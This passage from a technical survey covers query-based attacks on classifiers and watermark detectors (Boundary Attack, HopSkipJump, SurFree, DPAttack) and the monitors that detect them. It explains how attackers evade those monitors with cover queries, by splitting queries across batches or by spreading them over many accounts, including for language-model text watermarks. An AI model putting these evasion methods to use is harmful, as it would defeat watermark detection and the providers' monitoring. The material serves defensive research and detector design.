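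The public contest Break Our Watermarking System, which ran from December 2005 to June 2006, provided a harder test. Contestants had to remove the watermark from three 512-by-512-pixel images with as little damage as possible. *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System* (Comesaña and Pérez-González, 2007) describes a single iteration that removed all three watermarks with a root-mean-square change of 0.3 to 0.4 grey levels per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255. The team that won the first stage of the contest needed a change of about 2.8.

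The comparison is unfair to the winners, who had to use the contest's online detectors. Comesaña and Pérez-González did not compete. They had found the secret key in a nine-day search, so they could run the detector on their own computers as often as they liked. They needed to because each iteration takes a bisection for each of 262,144 pixels, or more than five million queries at 20 per bisection. An attacker can use fewer queries by estimating only part of the gradient. With 4,096 components, which would take about 80,000 queries, the change was already below 2.6 grey levels.

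When a reviewer captured the three attacked images from the PDF of the paper, the detector found the watermark again in two of them. Comesaña and Pérez-González think that the capture blurred the images and removed more of the attack than of the watermark. This supports Biggio and colleagues' objection that an input changed just enough to cross the boundary is easy to push back across it.

### The Boundary Attack

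Brendel and colleagues brought hard-label attacks to deep networks for natural images with the Boundary Attack, a random walk beside the boundary. The attacker starts with random noise if any wrong class will do, or with an image of the wanted class, and then repeats these steps:

1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original.
2. Query the new image. If the classifier no longer gives a wrong answer of the kind the attacker wants, undo the step.
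3. Otherwise take a small step towards the original and query again. Keep it if the image is still misclassified.

The attacker needs only a rule for the size of the steps, not bisection or a gradient. At a small enough scale the boundary looks flat, so about half of all sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. The attacker shortens the steps if far fewer than half do, and lengthens them if half or more do. A similar rule sets the size of the steps towards the original, which shrinks to zero as the walk converges.

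On ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the Boundary Attack's changes were about as small as those from attacks with full access to the network. The median squared change per pixel value was $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $0.75 \times 10^{-7}$ for DeepFool, one such attack. But the Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool ran the network forwards 7 times and backwards 37 times. Attackers who only want a change that people won't notice can stop much sooner. In one example, an image that began as a Dalmatian looked clearly like a cat after about 10,000 queries, while the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

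Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one for recognising brands and one for celebrities, using only the name each model returned. Most of these attacks needed much larger changes than the attacks on ResNet-50 did, and some left slightly visible noise.

Hard-label attacks also get around defences that only hide the gradient. Defensive distillation, for example, retrains a network so that its gradients nearly vanish. This stopped a simple gradient attack completely, but it hardly moved the boundary, so the median squared change made by the Boundary Attack on handwritten digits rose only from 0.0036 to 0.0042.

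### HopSkipJump and the gradient at the boundary

The Boundary Attack discards every step that the classifier rejects, although a rejected step reveals as much about the boundary's direction as an accepted one. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both. From a boundary point $x$, the attacker draws $B$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_B$ of length 1, queries a point a small distance $\delta$ along each, and computes

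$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b,$$

where $\phi$ is $+1$ if the classifier gives a wrong answer of the kind the attacker wants and $-1$ if it doesn't.

The average works for the same reason as a spread-spectrum watermark detector. It adds the directions that lean towards the misclassified side and subtracts those that lean away, so every term contributes a component perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the misclassified side. The components along the boundary are random and mostly cancel.

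The errors in the estimate cancel slowly when there are many dimensions. For a flat boundary, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true perpendicular is roughly $0.8\sqrt{B/d}$, where $B$ is the number of queries and $d$ is the number of dimensions, which is much larger than $B$. With 100 queries, the estimate is about 82 degrees off for a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels. For one of 224 by 224 pixels, it is nearly 89 degrees off, close to the 90 degrees expected of a random guess. Later attacks therefore restrict the random directions to a smaller set, usually smooth, low-frequency patterns.

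The estimate also depends on $x$ being extremely close to the boundary. If $x$ lies on the misclassified side at a distance $h$, a query crosses the boundary only if its direction has a component towards the boundary greater than $h/\delta$. In $d$ dimensions, that component is typically only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for a random direction, or 0.018 for the smaller photograph. If $h$ is a tenth of $\delta$, fewer than one query in ten million crosses the boundary. All the answers are then $+1$, and the estimate is an average of random directions unrelated to the boundary. If $h$ is a hundredth of $\delta$, about 29% of the queries cross, and the average is useful again.

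Making $\delta$ larger would produce more crossings, but over longer distances the boundary's curvature distorts the estimate. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright set $\delta$ to the current distance from the original divided by $d$, and bisect to a precision $\sqrt{d}$ times finer than $\delta$. They also subtract the average answer from each answer before weighting the directions, which reduces the noise when most answers are the same. The bisection takes about 18 queries for the smaller photograph and 26 for the larger one.

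After estimating the gradient, the attacker steps along it into the misclassified region, halving the step if it lands on the wrong side, and then bisects back towards the original. In the spam filter, a step of length 1 from $(2, 1)$ along the exact perpendicular leads to $(1.4, 0.2)$. Bisecting from there towards $(4, 2)$ ends at $(2.27, 0.8)$, which is 2.11 from the original instead of 2.24. A second round reduces the distance to 2.05.

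The first batch has 100 directions, and later batches grow with the square root of the number of rounds. The table gives the median distance from the original for attacks on a ResNet-50 network using 100 ImageNet photographs, where any wrong class counted as success. Like the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, the Opt attack looks for the direction in which the boundary is closest.

| Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt | HopSkipJump |
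|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

A distance of 2.30 is a change of about 1.5 levels out of 255 in each pixel value. Forcing a particular wrong class was much harder, and HopSkipJump's median distance was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that the attack can get stuck when it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class.

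Rounding in ordinary image files hinders this attack too. For a small photograph at a distance of 2 from the original, the random steps change each pixel value by only about 1/300 of a level, so the attacker would have to take larger steps, which give a rougher estimate.

### SurFree and the debt to watermarking

While HopSkipJump is estimating a gradient, the best image found so far doesn't improve. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) uses no queries to estimate gradients and tries many directions instead.

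Let $x_b$ be a boundary point at distance $r$ from the original $x_o$, and let $u$ be the direction from $x_o$ to $x_b$. The attacker picks a random direction $v$ at right angles to $u$ and considers only the plane that contains both. If the boundary crosses this plane in a straight line, the point on the line nearest to $x_o$ must lie on the circle that has $x_o$ and $x_b$ at opposite ends of a diameter. The attacker therefore searches the points

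$$z(\theta) = x_o + r\cos\theta\,(\cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, v),$$

which are at a distance of $r\cos\theta$ from the original. Larger angles give smaller changes, until the circle crosses the boundary and the classifier answers correctly again.

The attacker first tries 30 degrees on both sides, then 20 and then 10. If all six queries fail, the attacker drops $v$ and draws another direction. If one succeeds, a bisection over the angle finds the crossing in at most ten more queries. For the spam filter, starting from $(2, 1)$, 30 degrees fails on both sides and 20 degrees succeeds on one. Bisection between 20 and 30 degrees ends at 26.6 degrees, which gives the nearest boundary point. An image has far more dimensions, so each direction brings only a small gain and the attacker must try many.

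Maho and colleagues attacked ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, using 350 ImageNet photographs. After 500 queries, SurFree had brought 44% of them within a distance of 10, or about 6.6 levels per pixel value, compared with 13% for HopSkipJump. After 2,000 queries, the figures were 73% and 40%. SurFree's advantage over gradient estimation does not last, since at 10,000 queries its mean distance was 2.72, compared with 2.09 for QEBA, which estimates gradients from low-frequency patterns.

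Part of SurFree's advantage comes from how it chooses random directions. Its mean distance after 1,000 queries was 17.2 when it drew directions pixel by pixel, and 10.2 when it used patterns built from the same small blocks as JPEG compression and shaped to follow the image's content.

According to Maho and colleagues, the methods used in these attacks were already present in watermarking research going back to 1997: bisection onto the boundary, gradient estimates at a boundary point, and searches in fewer dimensions. They call HopSkipJump "very similar" to the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack. The two attacks follow the same loop, but the older one needs many more queries because it runs a whole bisection for every component of the gradient. HopSkipJump makes one query for each random direction and can manage with a few hundred directions.

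SurFree's closest predecessor also comes from the watermarking contest. Earl (2007), in *Tangential sensitivity analysis of watermarks using prior information*, followed the boundary without estimating its perpendicular, and scaled the search directions to what people can see. Comesaña and Pérez-González report that Earl removed the watermarks with slightly more than 1,500 queries and a distortion of about 3 to 5 grey levels per pixel. SurFree also gives up some precision to save queries.

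### Attacks of 2025 and 2026

Recent hard-label attacks mostly refine these ideas. *GuidedRay* sorts them by whether they estimate the boundary's local direction, optimise a search direction, or use the boundary's geometry. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the second kind with acceleration techniques from optimisation. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) extends hard-label attacks to structured data, such as the rows of a table. Its attacker makes increasingly large random changes until the model's answer switches, then bisects to locate the boundary.

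The biggest reductions in queries have come from attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value and ignore the total. RayS, for example, raises or lowers every value by the same amount $r$, so a direction is a pattern of plus and minus signs. The attacker flips the signs in half of the image, then in quarters, eighths and so on, and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. RayS uses bisection to measure the distance for each promising pattern. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of these measurements by comparing two patterns at the same $r$. If only one of them fools the classifier, that one is better, and the attacker doesn't need to find exactly where either crosses the boundary.

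*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, which improves the starting pattern. Networks tend to be most sensitive to noise at the frequencies where natural images vary most, so the attacker builds the first pattern from the image's own frequencies, without any queries. On ResNet-50, this pattern reached the boundary at an average $r$ of 0.078, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attacker then flips neighbouring pixels with the same sign together, which leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 units to adjust instead of 150,528 separate values.

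The table shows the percentage of 200 images that each attack made the model assign to any wrong class without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05, or about 13 levels out of 255. TtBA is a recent attack that estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The CLIP model is a large network trained on images with captions, and ObjectNet is a set of photographs of everyday objects.

| Model and dataset | Query limit | HopSkipJump | TtBA | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
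|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 55.0 |
| | 100 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 66.0 |
| | 1,000 | 20.5 | 32.5 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 97.5 |
| CLIP model, ObjectNet | 50 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 39.5 |
| | 1,000 | 25.0 | 32.5 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| | 15,000 | 33.0 | 83.0 | 91.5 | 95.5 | 98.0 |

The figures for HopSkipJump look too low. With 5,000 queries on ResNet-50, it succeeded on 21% of the images in this comparison. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright used the same number of queries and the same kind of network, and found that the largest change to any pixel value had a median of 0.017, so more than half of their images met the 0.05 limit. The two teams used different images, and perhaps different versions of the attack. The differences between RayS, ADBA and DPAttack are more reliable because all three search for the same kind of change.

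Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services under the same limit. DPAttack succeeded on every image for Imagga and Google, 90% for Baidu and 75% for Tencent, averaging about 20 queries per success. ADBA's success rates ranged from 33% to 83%. Networks trained to resist altered images were harder to fool. On one such ImageNet network, DPAttack succeeded on about half the images within 1,000 queries.

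Such a small number of queries can be enough because the attacker needs only a rough match with the gradient. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments with an attack that uses the classifier's scores. In those experiments, getting the signs right for the 20% to 30% of values with the largest gradients fooled the classifier more than 70% of the time.

### Where the queries fall

To detect these attacks, a defender can look for queries that lie close to the boundary or on one straight line. Which of these signs appear depends on the step of the attack.

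| Step | Close to the boundary | On one line |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection towards the original (Blind Newton, HopSkipJump, RayS) | the later queries | yes |
| Bisection over an angle (SurFree) | the later queries | no, on an arc |
| Random queries around a boundary point (HopSkipJump) | all | no |
| Random walk (Boundary Attack) | most, after the early steps | no |
| Trying shorter and shorter steps (HopSkipJump) | seldom | yes |
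| Comparing sign patterns (ADBA, DPAttack) | more as the flipped areas shrink | only while reducing $r$ |
| Drawing random noise or choosing an image to start from | rarely | no |

The share of queries that belong to line searches also matters. In HopSkipJump's first round, about 100 queries surround a boundary point and only 18 to 26 belong to the bisection, whose share shrinks as the batches grow. In the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, nearly all queries belong to line searches, each along a slightly different line through the marked signal. DPAttack makes only about 20 queries per image, so a defender has little to count unless the attacker alters many images from the same account.

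## Counting queries close to the boundary

Watermarking researchers first tried to stop line-search attacks by changing the detector. Some gave it a fractal boundary, but Tondi and colleagues point out that an attacker can work with the boundary's smooth envelope instead, and that a complicated boundary usually makes the detector less accurate. Others built zero-knowledge detectors, which reveal only the final yes or no, but the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack works with that answer alone.

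*Are you threatening me?* (Barni, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues, 2014) leaves the original detector unchanged and adds a second one to detect attacks. One version of the second detector checks for queries along a straight line. The other, the margin monitor, is based only on the assumption that an attacker must send many queries close to the boundary to succeed, so it can catch random walks and gradient estimates as well as line searches.

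### The monitor and its threshold

Quiring and colleagues write the arrangement as a formula. A function $m$ reads the current query $x_t$ and the $l$ queries before it and decides whether they look like an attack. A rule $\psi$ then determines what the user receives:

$$f_m(x_t) = \psi\big(f(x_t),\; m(x_t, x_{t-1}, \dots, x_{t-l})\big).$$

If $m$ detects no attack, $\psi$ returns the classifier's true answer. If $m$ detects one, the service can block the user, return misleading answers or switch to a more complicated detection function. Honest users notice no difference until there is an alarm, and a service can add the monitor to a classifier that is already running.

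In its simplest form, the monitor does the following:

1. Compute the distance from the query to the decision boundary.
2. Mark the query as inside the margin if that distance is at most $h$, the margin's half-width.
3. Count the marked queries among the last $N$.
4. Raise an alarm if the count reaches a threshold $T$.

For a linear classifier, the distance from a query to the boundary is $|F(x)|/\|a\|$. The classifier already computes the score $F(x)$, so the monitor adds only a division. A curved boundary has no such exact formula, but a defender who owns the model can approximate the distance by dividing the score by the length of its gradient, which treats the boundary as flat near the query. The monitor needs to store only one bit per query, recording whether it was close to the boundary, so it can keep long histories in little memory.

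The threshold depends on how often honest queries fall inside the margin. If each does so independently with probability $p$, the probability of a false alarm is

$$P_F = \sum_{k=T}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

The defender sets a limit on $P_F$ and uses the smallest $T$ that respects it.

### Why bisection fills the margin

Query number $j$ of a bisection lies within $D/2^j$ of the boundary, where $D$ is the length of the starting segment. Once $D/2^j$ is smaller than $h$, every further query must fall inside the margin, so only about the first $\log_2(D/h)$ queries can fall outside it.

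The bisection traced earlier started from a segment of length 100 that crossed the boundary at 30. Suppose the margin extends 2 units on each side, from 28 to 32. Since $\log_2(100/2) \approx 5.6$, the sixth query and all later ones must fall inside the margin. The fourth and fifth did too, so seven of the ten queries were inside. If honest users spread their queries evenly over the segment, 4% would fall inside the margin, and the probability of seven or more out of ten doing so would be about 2 in 100 million.

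A search that continues to precision $e$ makes at least about $\log_2(h/e)$ queries inside the margin, however long the starting segment was. To avoid querying inside the margin, the attacker must stop when the remaining segment is about as long as $h$, so the estimated boundary point may be off by about $h$.

The alarm comes late in this example, though. With a limit of one false alarm per million batches of ten, the threshold is six, and the bisection reaches it at the ninth query. By then the attacker has narrowed the crossing to an interval of 0.39 units. The monitor can't prevent one rough line search, but most attacks need many. Copying a linear classifier, for example, takes about one per feature.

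### The gap around a watermark boundary

Honest users' queries to a watermark detector form two groups, one watermarked and one unwatermarked, with very few queries near the boundary between them.

In additive spread spectrum, the detector's sum has a standard deviation of $\sigma\gamma\sqrt{L}$ for a signal with $L$ entries, a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a watermark of strength $\gamma$. Its mean is 0 without the watermark and $L\gamma^2$ with it. In their experiments on images, Tondi and colleagues put the boundary halfway, at $L\gamma^2/2$. The distance from either mean to the boundary, in standard deviations, is then

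$$\frac{L\gamma^2/2}{\sigma\gamma\sqrt{L}} = \frac{\sqrt{L}\,\gamma}{2\sigma}.$$

With $L = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma/\sigma = 0.1$, as in the earlier example, the gap is 5 standard deviations. A margin of one standard deviation on each side of the boundary contains about 3 in 100,000 honest queries. The probability that three queries in an honest batch of 100 fall within this margin is about 5 in a billion.

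The gap grows with the square root of the signal's length, so a signal with four times as many entries has a gap of 10 standard deviations. At the original length, a watermark half as strong would reduce the gap to 2.5 standard deviations, and about 7% of honest queries would fall inside the same margin. But the detector would then also misjudge about one signal in 160, so its owner would probably want a stronger watermark anyway.

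Bisection places queries in this gap from the start. The midpoint between a typical marked signal and a typical unmarked one is close to the boundary, so even the attacker's first query lands inside the margin about 84% of the time. The sensitivity attack is even more conspicuous, because in the earlier example each of the 10,000 queries that reveal the pattern lies within 0.003 standard deviations of the boundary.

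### How wide to make the margin

A bisection's queries fall inside a wide margin sooner, but so do more honest queries, so the defender has to raise the threshold. The table shows this trade-off for the same watermark, with a batch of 100 queries and a limit of one false alarm per million honest batches. The attacker bisects between two signals that are 10 standard deviations apart, measured at right angles to the boundary.

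| Half-width, in standard deviations | Honest queries inside | Threshold | Alarm no later than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 in 10 million | 2 | 8th query |
| 0.5 | 3 in a million | 2 | 6th query |
| 1 | 3 in 100,000 | 3 | 6th query |
| 2 | 1 in 740 | 5 | 7th query |
| 3 | 1 in 44 | 13 | 14th query |

The exact width of the margin hardly matters between 0.1 and 2 standard deviations, because halving it gives the attacker only about one more unobserved query. Above 2 standard deviations, the margin overlaps the two groups of honest signals, and the threshold rises quickly.

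This alarm comes early enough to protect the watermark. After five answers, the attacker knows the detector's sum at the crossing only to within about 310, but has to bring the sum within 2 of the threshold to read the pattern entry by entry. The result fits the finding of Barni and colleagues that a few observations are enough to recognise an attack.

These probabilities depend on honest signals behaving as the model assumes, and Tondi and colleagues acknowledge that real images are far from Gaussian. That may not matter much, because a sum of thousands of terms with random signs is often close to Gaussian even when the individual pixels are not. Heavily compressed images are a bigger problem because they can end up near the boundary. Suppose compression moves one honest query in a thousand into the margin of one standard deviation. With a threshold of three, the monitor would then raise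 a false alarm on about 150 of every million honest batches, which is 30,000 times as many as the model predicts.

The binomial formula also assumes that honest queries are independent, but a user who checks a badly compressed film frame by frame may send dozens of near-boundary queries in a row. The defender should therefore set the threshold from recorded honest traffic and count related files as one query where possible.

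### Classifiers without a gap

A watermark's designer can create a gap by making the pattern longer or stronger, but the designer of a learned classifier has to accept whatever inputs people send, and some are ambiguous. For example, some readers want newsletters that others consider spam, and any reasonable boundary for a spam filter will pass close to many of these newsletters.

Ordinary inputs also lie closer to the boundary in image classifiers than in the watermark example. There, a typical unmarked signal has a length of 1,000, measured as a vector, and lies 50 from the boundary, or 5% of its own length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an average of about 0.2% for GoogLeNet. A margin that suits the watermark would contain nearly all the ordinary photographs sent to such a network.

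The defender can narrow the margin, but without a gap the share of honest queries inside it falls only roughly in proportion to its width. In the traced bisection, narrowing the margin from 2 units on each side to 0.125 reduces the honest share from 4% to 0.25%, but it also reduces the number of the attacker's queries inside from seven to three. About two in a million honest batches would have at least three queries inside the narrower margin, so the evidence from this one search is roughly 100 times weaker than with the wider margin.

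How narrow the defender can make the margin depends on how precisely the attacker needs to locate the boundary. HopSkipJump has to take its random samples extremely close to the boundary, so even a very narrow margin will contain them. But an attacker who only wants a misclassified image, and accepts a change 1% larger than necessary, can stop much farther from the boundary. If the margin is narrower than that distance, the attacker can finish without entering it.

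Honest users also differ in how often they submit queries near the boundary. Suppose that 2% of all honest queries fall inside the margin. To limit false alarms to one per million batches of 100 queries, the defender needs a threshold of 12 queries inside the margin. A user who mostly submits difficult cases, and has 10% of them inside the margin, would trigger an alarm on about 30% of batches. This could easily happen to a doctor who asks for a second opinion only on unclear scans. The defender can compare each user with that user's own history, but an attacker could then build up a history of ambiguous queries before starting the attack.

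### Cover queries and batch length

The 2014 analysis assumed that each batch came entirely from honest users or entirely from an attacker. In practice an attacker can mix in cover queries, harmless-looking inputs that reveal nothing useful. These use up places in the batch without lowering the count, so the attacker sends fewer margin queries before the monitor resets its count.

The next table shows how many cover queries an attacker must add to stay below the threshold while making 10,000 margin queries, enough to read the whole pattern in the watermark example. The margin is one standard deviation on each side of the boundary, and the threshold allows one false alarm per million honest batches. All cover queries fall outside the margin.

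| Batch length | Threshold | Margin queries per batch without an alarm | Total queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 3 | 3.3 million |
| 10,000 | 7 | 6 | 17 million |

Longer batches force the attacker to send more cover queries, because the threshold rises much more slowly than the batch length. The expense may not stop the attack. At Google's lowest 2016 price for predictions, 17 million queries would cost about $8,300, compared with $5 for the 10,000 useful ones. The delay may matter more, since 17 million queries at one per second take over six months. Tondi and colleagues note that many uses of audio and video watermarks work in real time, where spreading an attack over many batches can be a serious problem for the attacker. An attacker who sends fewer queries locates the boundary less precisely and has to distort the signal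 more.

Tondi and colleagues also describe a dilemma for the defender in choosing the batch length. If batches are too long, the attack may succeed before the monitor reaches a decision, but short batches let the attacker spread the attack across batches, with a few useful queries in each. A running count helps with long batches because the monitor can raise the alarm as soon as the count reaches the threshold.

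Fixed batches have another weakness. With a threshold of three, an attacker who knows where the batches begin can avoid an alarm by sending two margin queries at the end of one batch and two at the start of the next. A sliding window over the last $N$ queries would catch this, but the defender then tests the traffic after every query, so false alarms become more frequent unless the threshold is raised. A service could catch both quick and slow attacks by running a short window and a long one together and dividing the permitted false alarms between them.

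*On the effectiveness of meta-detection for countering oracle attacks in watermarking* (Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues, 2015) extends the analysis of the margin monitor to batches that mix honest and attacking queries. It derives conditions for powerful testing, in which the probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed attack both approach zero as the signal gets longer. In their later paper on line searches, Tondi and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the monitor is certain to detect the attack only if the number of attacking queries grows faster than $\log L$.

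The sensitivity attack easily meets this condition because it needs about one query for each of the $L$ entries. A single bisection does not meet it, because the number of queries grows only in proportion to $\log L$. The distance between a marked and an unmarked signal grows with $\sqrt{L}$, so making the signal four times as long doubles the distance and adds only one query to the search.

Meeting the condition is sufficient for detection, but the monitor may also catch attacks that don't meet it, so a bisection won't necessarily escape. The condition gives only a growth rate, which leaves out constant factors, so a defender can't use it to set a threshold for a particular detector. For example, the natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9, but it doesn't follow that nine attacking queries would escape detection or that ten would be caught.

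### Counting by account or across the service

If many people share a detector and the monitor counts all their queries together, honest users can unintentionally provide cover for an attacker. Tondi and colleagues point out that this is mathematically the same problem as when an attacker sends cover queries.

Counting each account separately removes this cover, but an attacker can get around it by opening many accounts. For example, in a service with 1,000 accounts that send 100 queries each, the watermark detector has a threshold of three margin queries per account, so an attacker can send two from each account without raising an alarm. Honest users send only about three margin queries in total, and a count across the whole service needs a threshold of 16. The attacker would typically reach that threshold with seven accounts.

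The same comparison is less favourable for a learned classifier with 2% of honest queries inside the margin. Honest users then send about 2,000 margin queries, and the threshold for the whole service is about 2,210. An attacker can add about 200 queries without triggering the alarm, compared with 11 from a single account. The service-wide count therefore detects an attacker who sends all 11 from each of about 20 accounts or more, while the per-account count limits what each account can send. A service-wide alarm doesn't identify the attacker, so the service can't respond by banning someone. It has to investigate further or change how it answers everyone.

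The response to an alarm can also reveal information. Suppose an attacker opens a new account and submits the same input enough times to reach the threshold if every query is counted. If the service blocks the account, the attacker learns that the input is within the margin around the boundary, which a hard label does not reveal. The service can make this harder by counting repeated inputs only once or by waiting a random time before blocking the account.

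### Watermarks in code and text

Yes-or-no detectors are still vulnerable to this kind of attack. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) describes how an attacker can remove a watermark from a computer program by changing one place at a time and querying the detector after each change. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of places that can carry the mark, and a code file may have only 10 to 30 of these. Only the last few queries are likely to come close to the boundary, so a margin monitor would have few to count.

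Monitoring has also received little formal treatment in this newer field. According to *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, the inventors of KGW, a watermark for text written by language models, acknowledged the risk and proposed monitoring access to the detector, but did not formalise the idea. The paper's own scheme lets only the provider run the detector by default. To limit the attack, the paper suggests restricting how often users can query and filtering out duplicate queries.

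A margin monitor also has to measure how close each query is to the boundary, which can conflict with users' privacy. *VOW* (2026) introduces a way to check text for a watermark without showing the text to the detection service. The user blinds each query before sending it, so the service cannot recognise related queries by their content. Blinding would also prevent a margin monitor from measuring distances, unless the service could compute them on the blinded text. A limit on the number of queries per account would still work, but it would restrict an honest user with many files to check as much as an attacker at the boundary.

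## Testing whether queries lie on one line

The alignment test, the second detector that Barni and colleagues proposed in 2014, checks whether a batch contains queries that lie on one straight line. A bisection's queries all lie on one line, while honest users rarely have a reason to submit several points from the same line. In 2017, Tondi and colleagues extended the test to attackers who hide the aligned queries among cover queries.

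The alignment test doesn't need the classifier's score or the distance to the boundary, so it can also catch the early steps of a search, which may fall well outside the margin. But the defender has to store whole queries instead of one bit for each. A batch of 300 grey images of 512 by 512 pixels takes about 79 megabytes. The defender must also be able to read the queries, so the test wouldn't work with the blinding in *VOW*.

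### A model of honest and attacking queries

Tondi and colleagues treat each query as a list of $L$ numbers. An honest user's unmarked signal consists of independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and variance $\sigma_X^2$, and a marked signal has the watermark added. Honest queries are independent of one another. An attacker starts with a marked signal $Y_1$ and an unmarked signal $Y_2$, and every further query is a mixture of the two:

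$$Y_i = \psi_i Y_1 + (1-\psi_i)\,Y_2 + N_i.$$

The number $\psi_i$, between 0 and 1, gives the query's position on the segment. Bisection starts at 0.5 and continues to 0.25 or 0.75. The last term, $N_i$, is a small amount of noise, mostly from rounding, with variance $\sigma_N^2$.

Without noise, the attacker's queries would all lie in the plane that contains $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, however many there were. Honest queries each point in a new direction, so a batch of $N$ spans $N$ dimensions. The alignment test checks whether a batch of $N$ queries spans fewer than $N$ dimensions.

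Suppose the signal variance is 10 and the noise variance is 1. The defender takes three queries and subtracts half of each of the first two from the third. If all three are honest, the remainder has a variance of $10 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 15$. If the third is the midpoint of the other two, the signals cancel and leave only the noise, with a variance of 1. The defender can estimate this variance from the thousands of entries in a signal, so the two cases are easy to distinguish.

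### The likelihood-ratio test

In practice the defender doesn't know where on the segment the queries lie, or which honest queries carry the watermark. Barni and colleagues therefore fit both explanations to the batch as closely as possible and compare them:

$$\Lambda = \log \max_{\psi} f_1(y \mid \psi) \;-\; \log \max_{s} f_0(y \mid s).$$

Here $f_1$ is the probability density of the batch $y$ if the queries lie on a line at positions $\psi$, and $f_0$ is its density if the queries are honest and $s$ lists the watermarked ones. The defender raises an alarm if $\Lambda$ reaches a threshold, which depends on the permitted rate of false alarms.

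The 2014 experiments used signals with 20,000 entries and a signal variance 8 to 12 times the noise variance. With only three queries, the probability of missing an attack was about $10^{-50}$ at a false-alarm probability of about $10^{-20}$. These probabilities are so small because each entry adds independent evidence. They hold only under the model, since no simulation could run long enough to observe such rare errors.

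Real users would cause false alarms far more often than once in $10^{20}$ batches. When one scene of a film fades into another, each frame mixes the two scenes, just as each query in a line search mixes two images. Someone who checks the film frame by frame would therefore submit several queries close to one line. Someone who uploads the same photograph at three brightness settings would do the same.

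### Hiding the line among cover queries

An attacker who knows about the alignment test will try to evade it. Tondi and colleagues considered modelling the contest as a game, but found this hard without restricting both sides too much. They instead assume that the attacker adds cover queries that imitate those of honest users. In a batch of $N$ queries, $D$ are these cover queries, drawn from the model of honest queries, and the other $N - D$ lie on the line. The cover queries make the batch look more honest without creating a new pattern for the defender to detect.

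Covers protect the attacker only because the defender cannot identify them, leave them out, and run the original test on the remaining queries. The exact test therefore has to consider every group of three or more queries that might form the line, and fit a position for each query in each group. For a batch of 50, this requires about $2.8 \times 10^{16}$ fits. Tondi and colleagues estimate that a computer solving a million fits per second would need more than 892 years.

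The defender can check queries three at a time instead of searching for the whole line at once, because any three points on the line are enough to reveal it. A batch of 50 queries contains only 19,600 groups of three, and a batch of 300 contains about 4.5 million, which a computer can still check. Tondi and colleagues instead test the entire batch in a single calculation.

### Three statistics from the covariance matrix

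The covariance of two queries measures how much their entries rise and fall together. It is close to zero for two unrelated images and large if one is partly a copy of the other. Tondi and colleagues subtract the watermark's estimated contribution from each query and arrange the covariances in an $N \times N$ covariance matrix, whose diagonal holds the variance of each query.

They propose three statistics that respond to missing dimensions:

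- The determinant is the square of the volume that the queries span, up to a scale factor. If one query is a mixture of others, the volume collapses.
- Sphericity is the logarithm of the determinant minus $N$ times the logarithm of the average variance. It is zero when all queries are uncorrelated and equally variable, and negative otherwise. Multiplying every query by the same number doesn't change it, so the defender doesn't need to know the usual variance.
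- The smallest eigenvalue is the lowest variance of any weighted combination of the queries, when the squares of the weights add up to 1. For a line search, such a combination is the midpoint minus half of each end.

The table gives their true values for five queries with a signal variance of 10 and a noise variance of 1. The searches query the two ends of the segment, then positions 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375.

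| Statistic | Five honest queries | Ends, midpoint and two covers | Five queries on one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Sphericity | 0 | −1.9 | −5.7 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 10 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

In general, the determinant is $\sigma_X^{2N}$ for an honest batch and $\sigma_X^{2(D+2)}\,\sigma_N^{2(N-D-2)}$ for an attack. The line's two endpoints count as honest signals, and each further query on the line replaces a factor of 10 with a factor of 1. Cover queries multiply both determinants by the same factor, so their ratio depends only on the number of queries on the line.

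A defender has to estimate these values from the $L$ entries of the signals, and the estimates get worse as the batch grows. Once the batch has as many queries as each signal has entries, the estimated determinant and smallest eigenvalue are zero even for honest users, so the test no longer works. Below that limit the calculation is quick. For 80 queries with 100 entries each, Tondi and colleagues computed the determinant in 0.17 milliseconds, the sphericity in 0.21 and the smallest eigenvalue in 1.4.

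### How few aligned queries are enough

The estimated determinant has a known distribution when the signals are long. Its logarithm is approximately Gaussian, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{-2\ln(1 - N/L)}.$$

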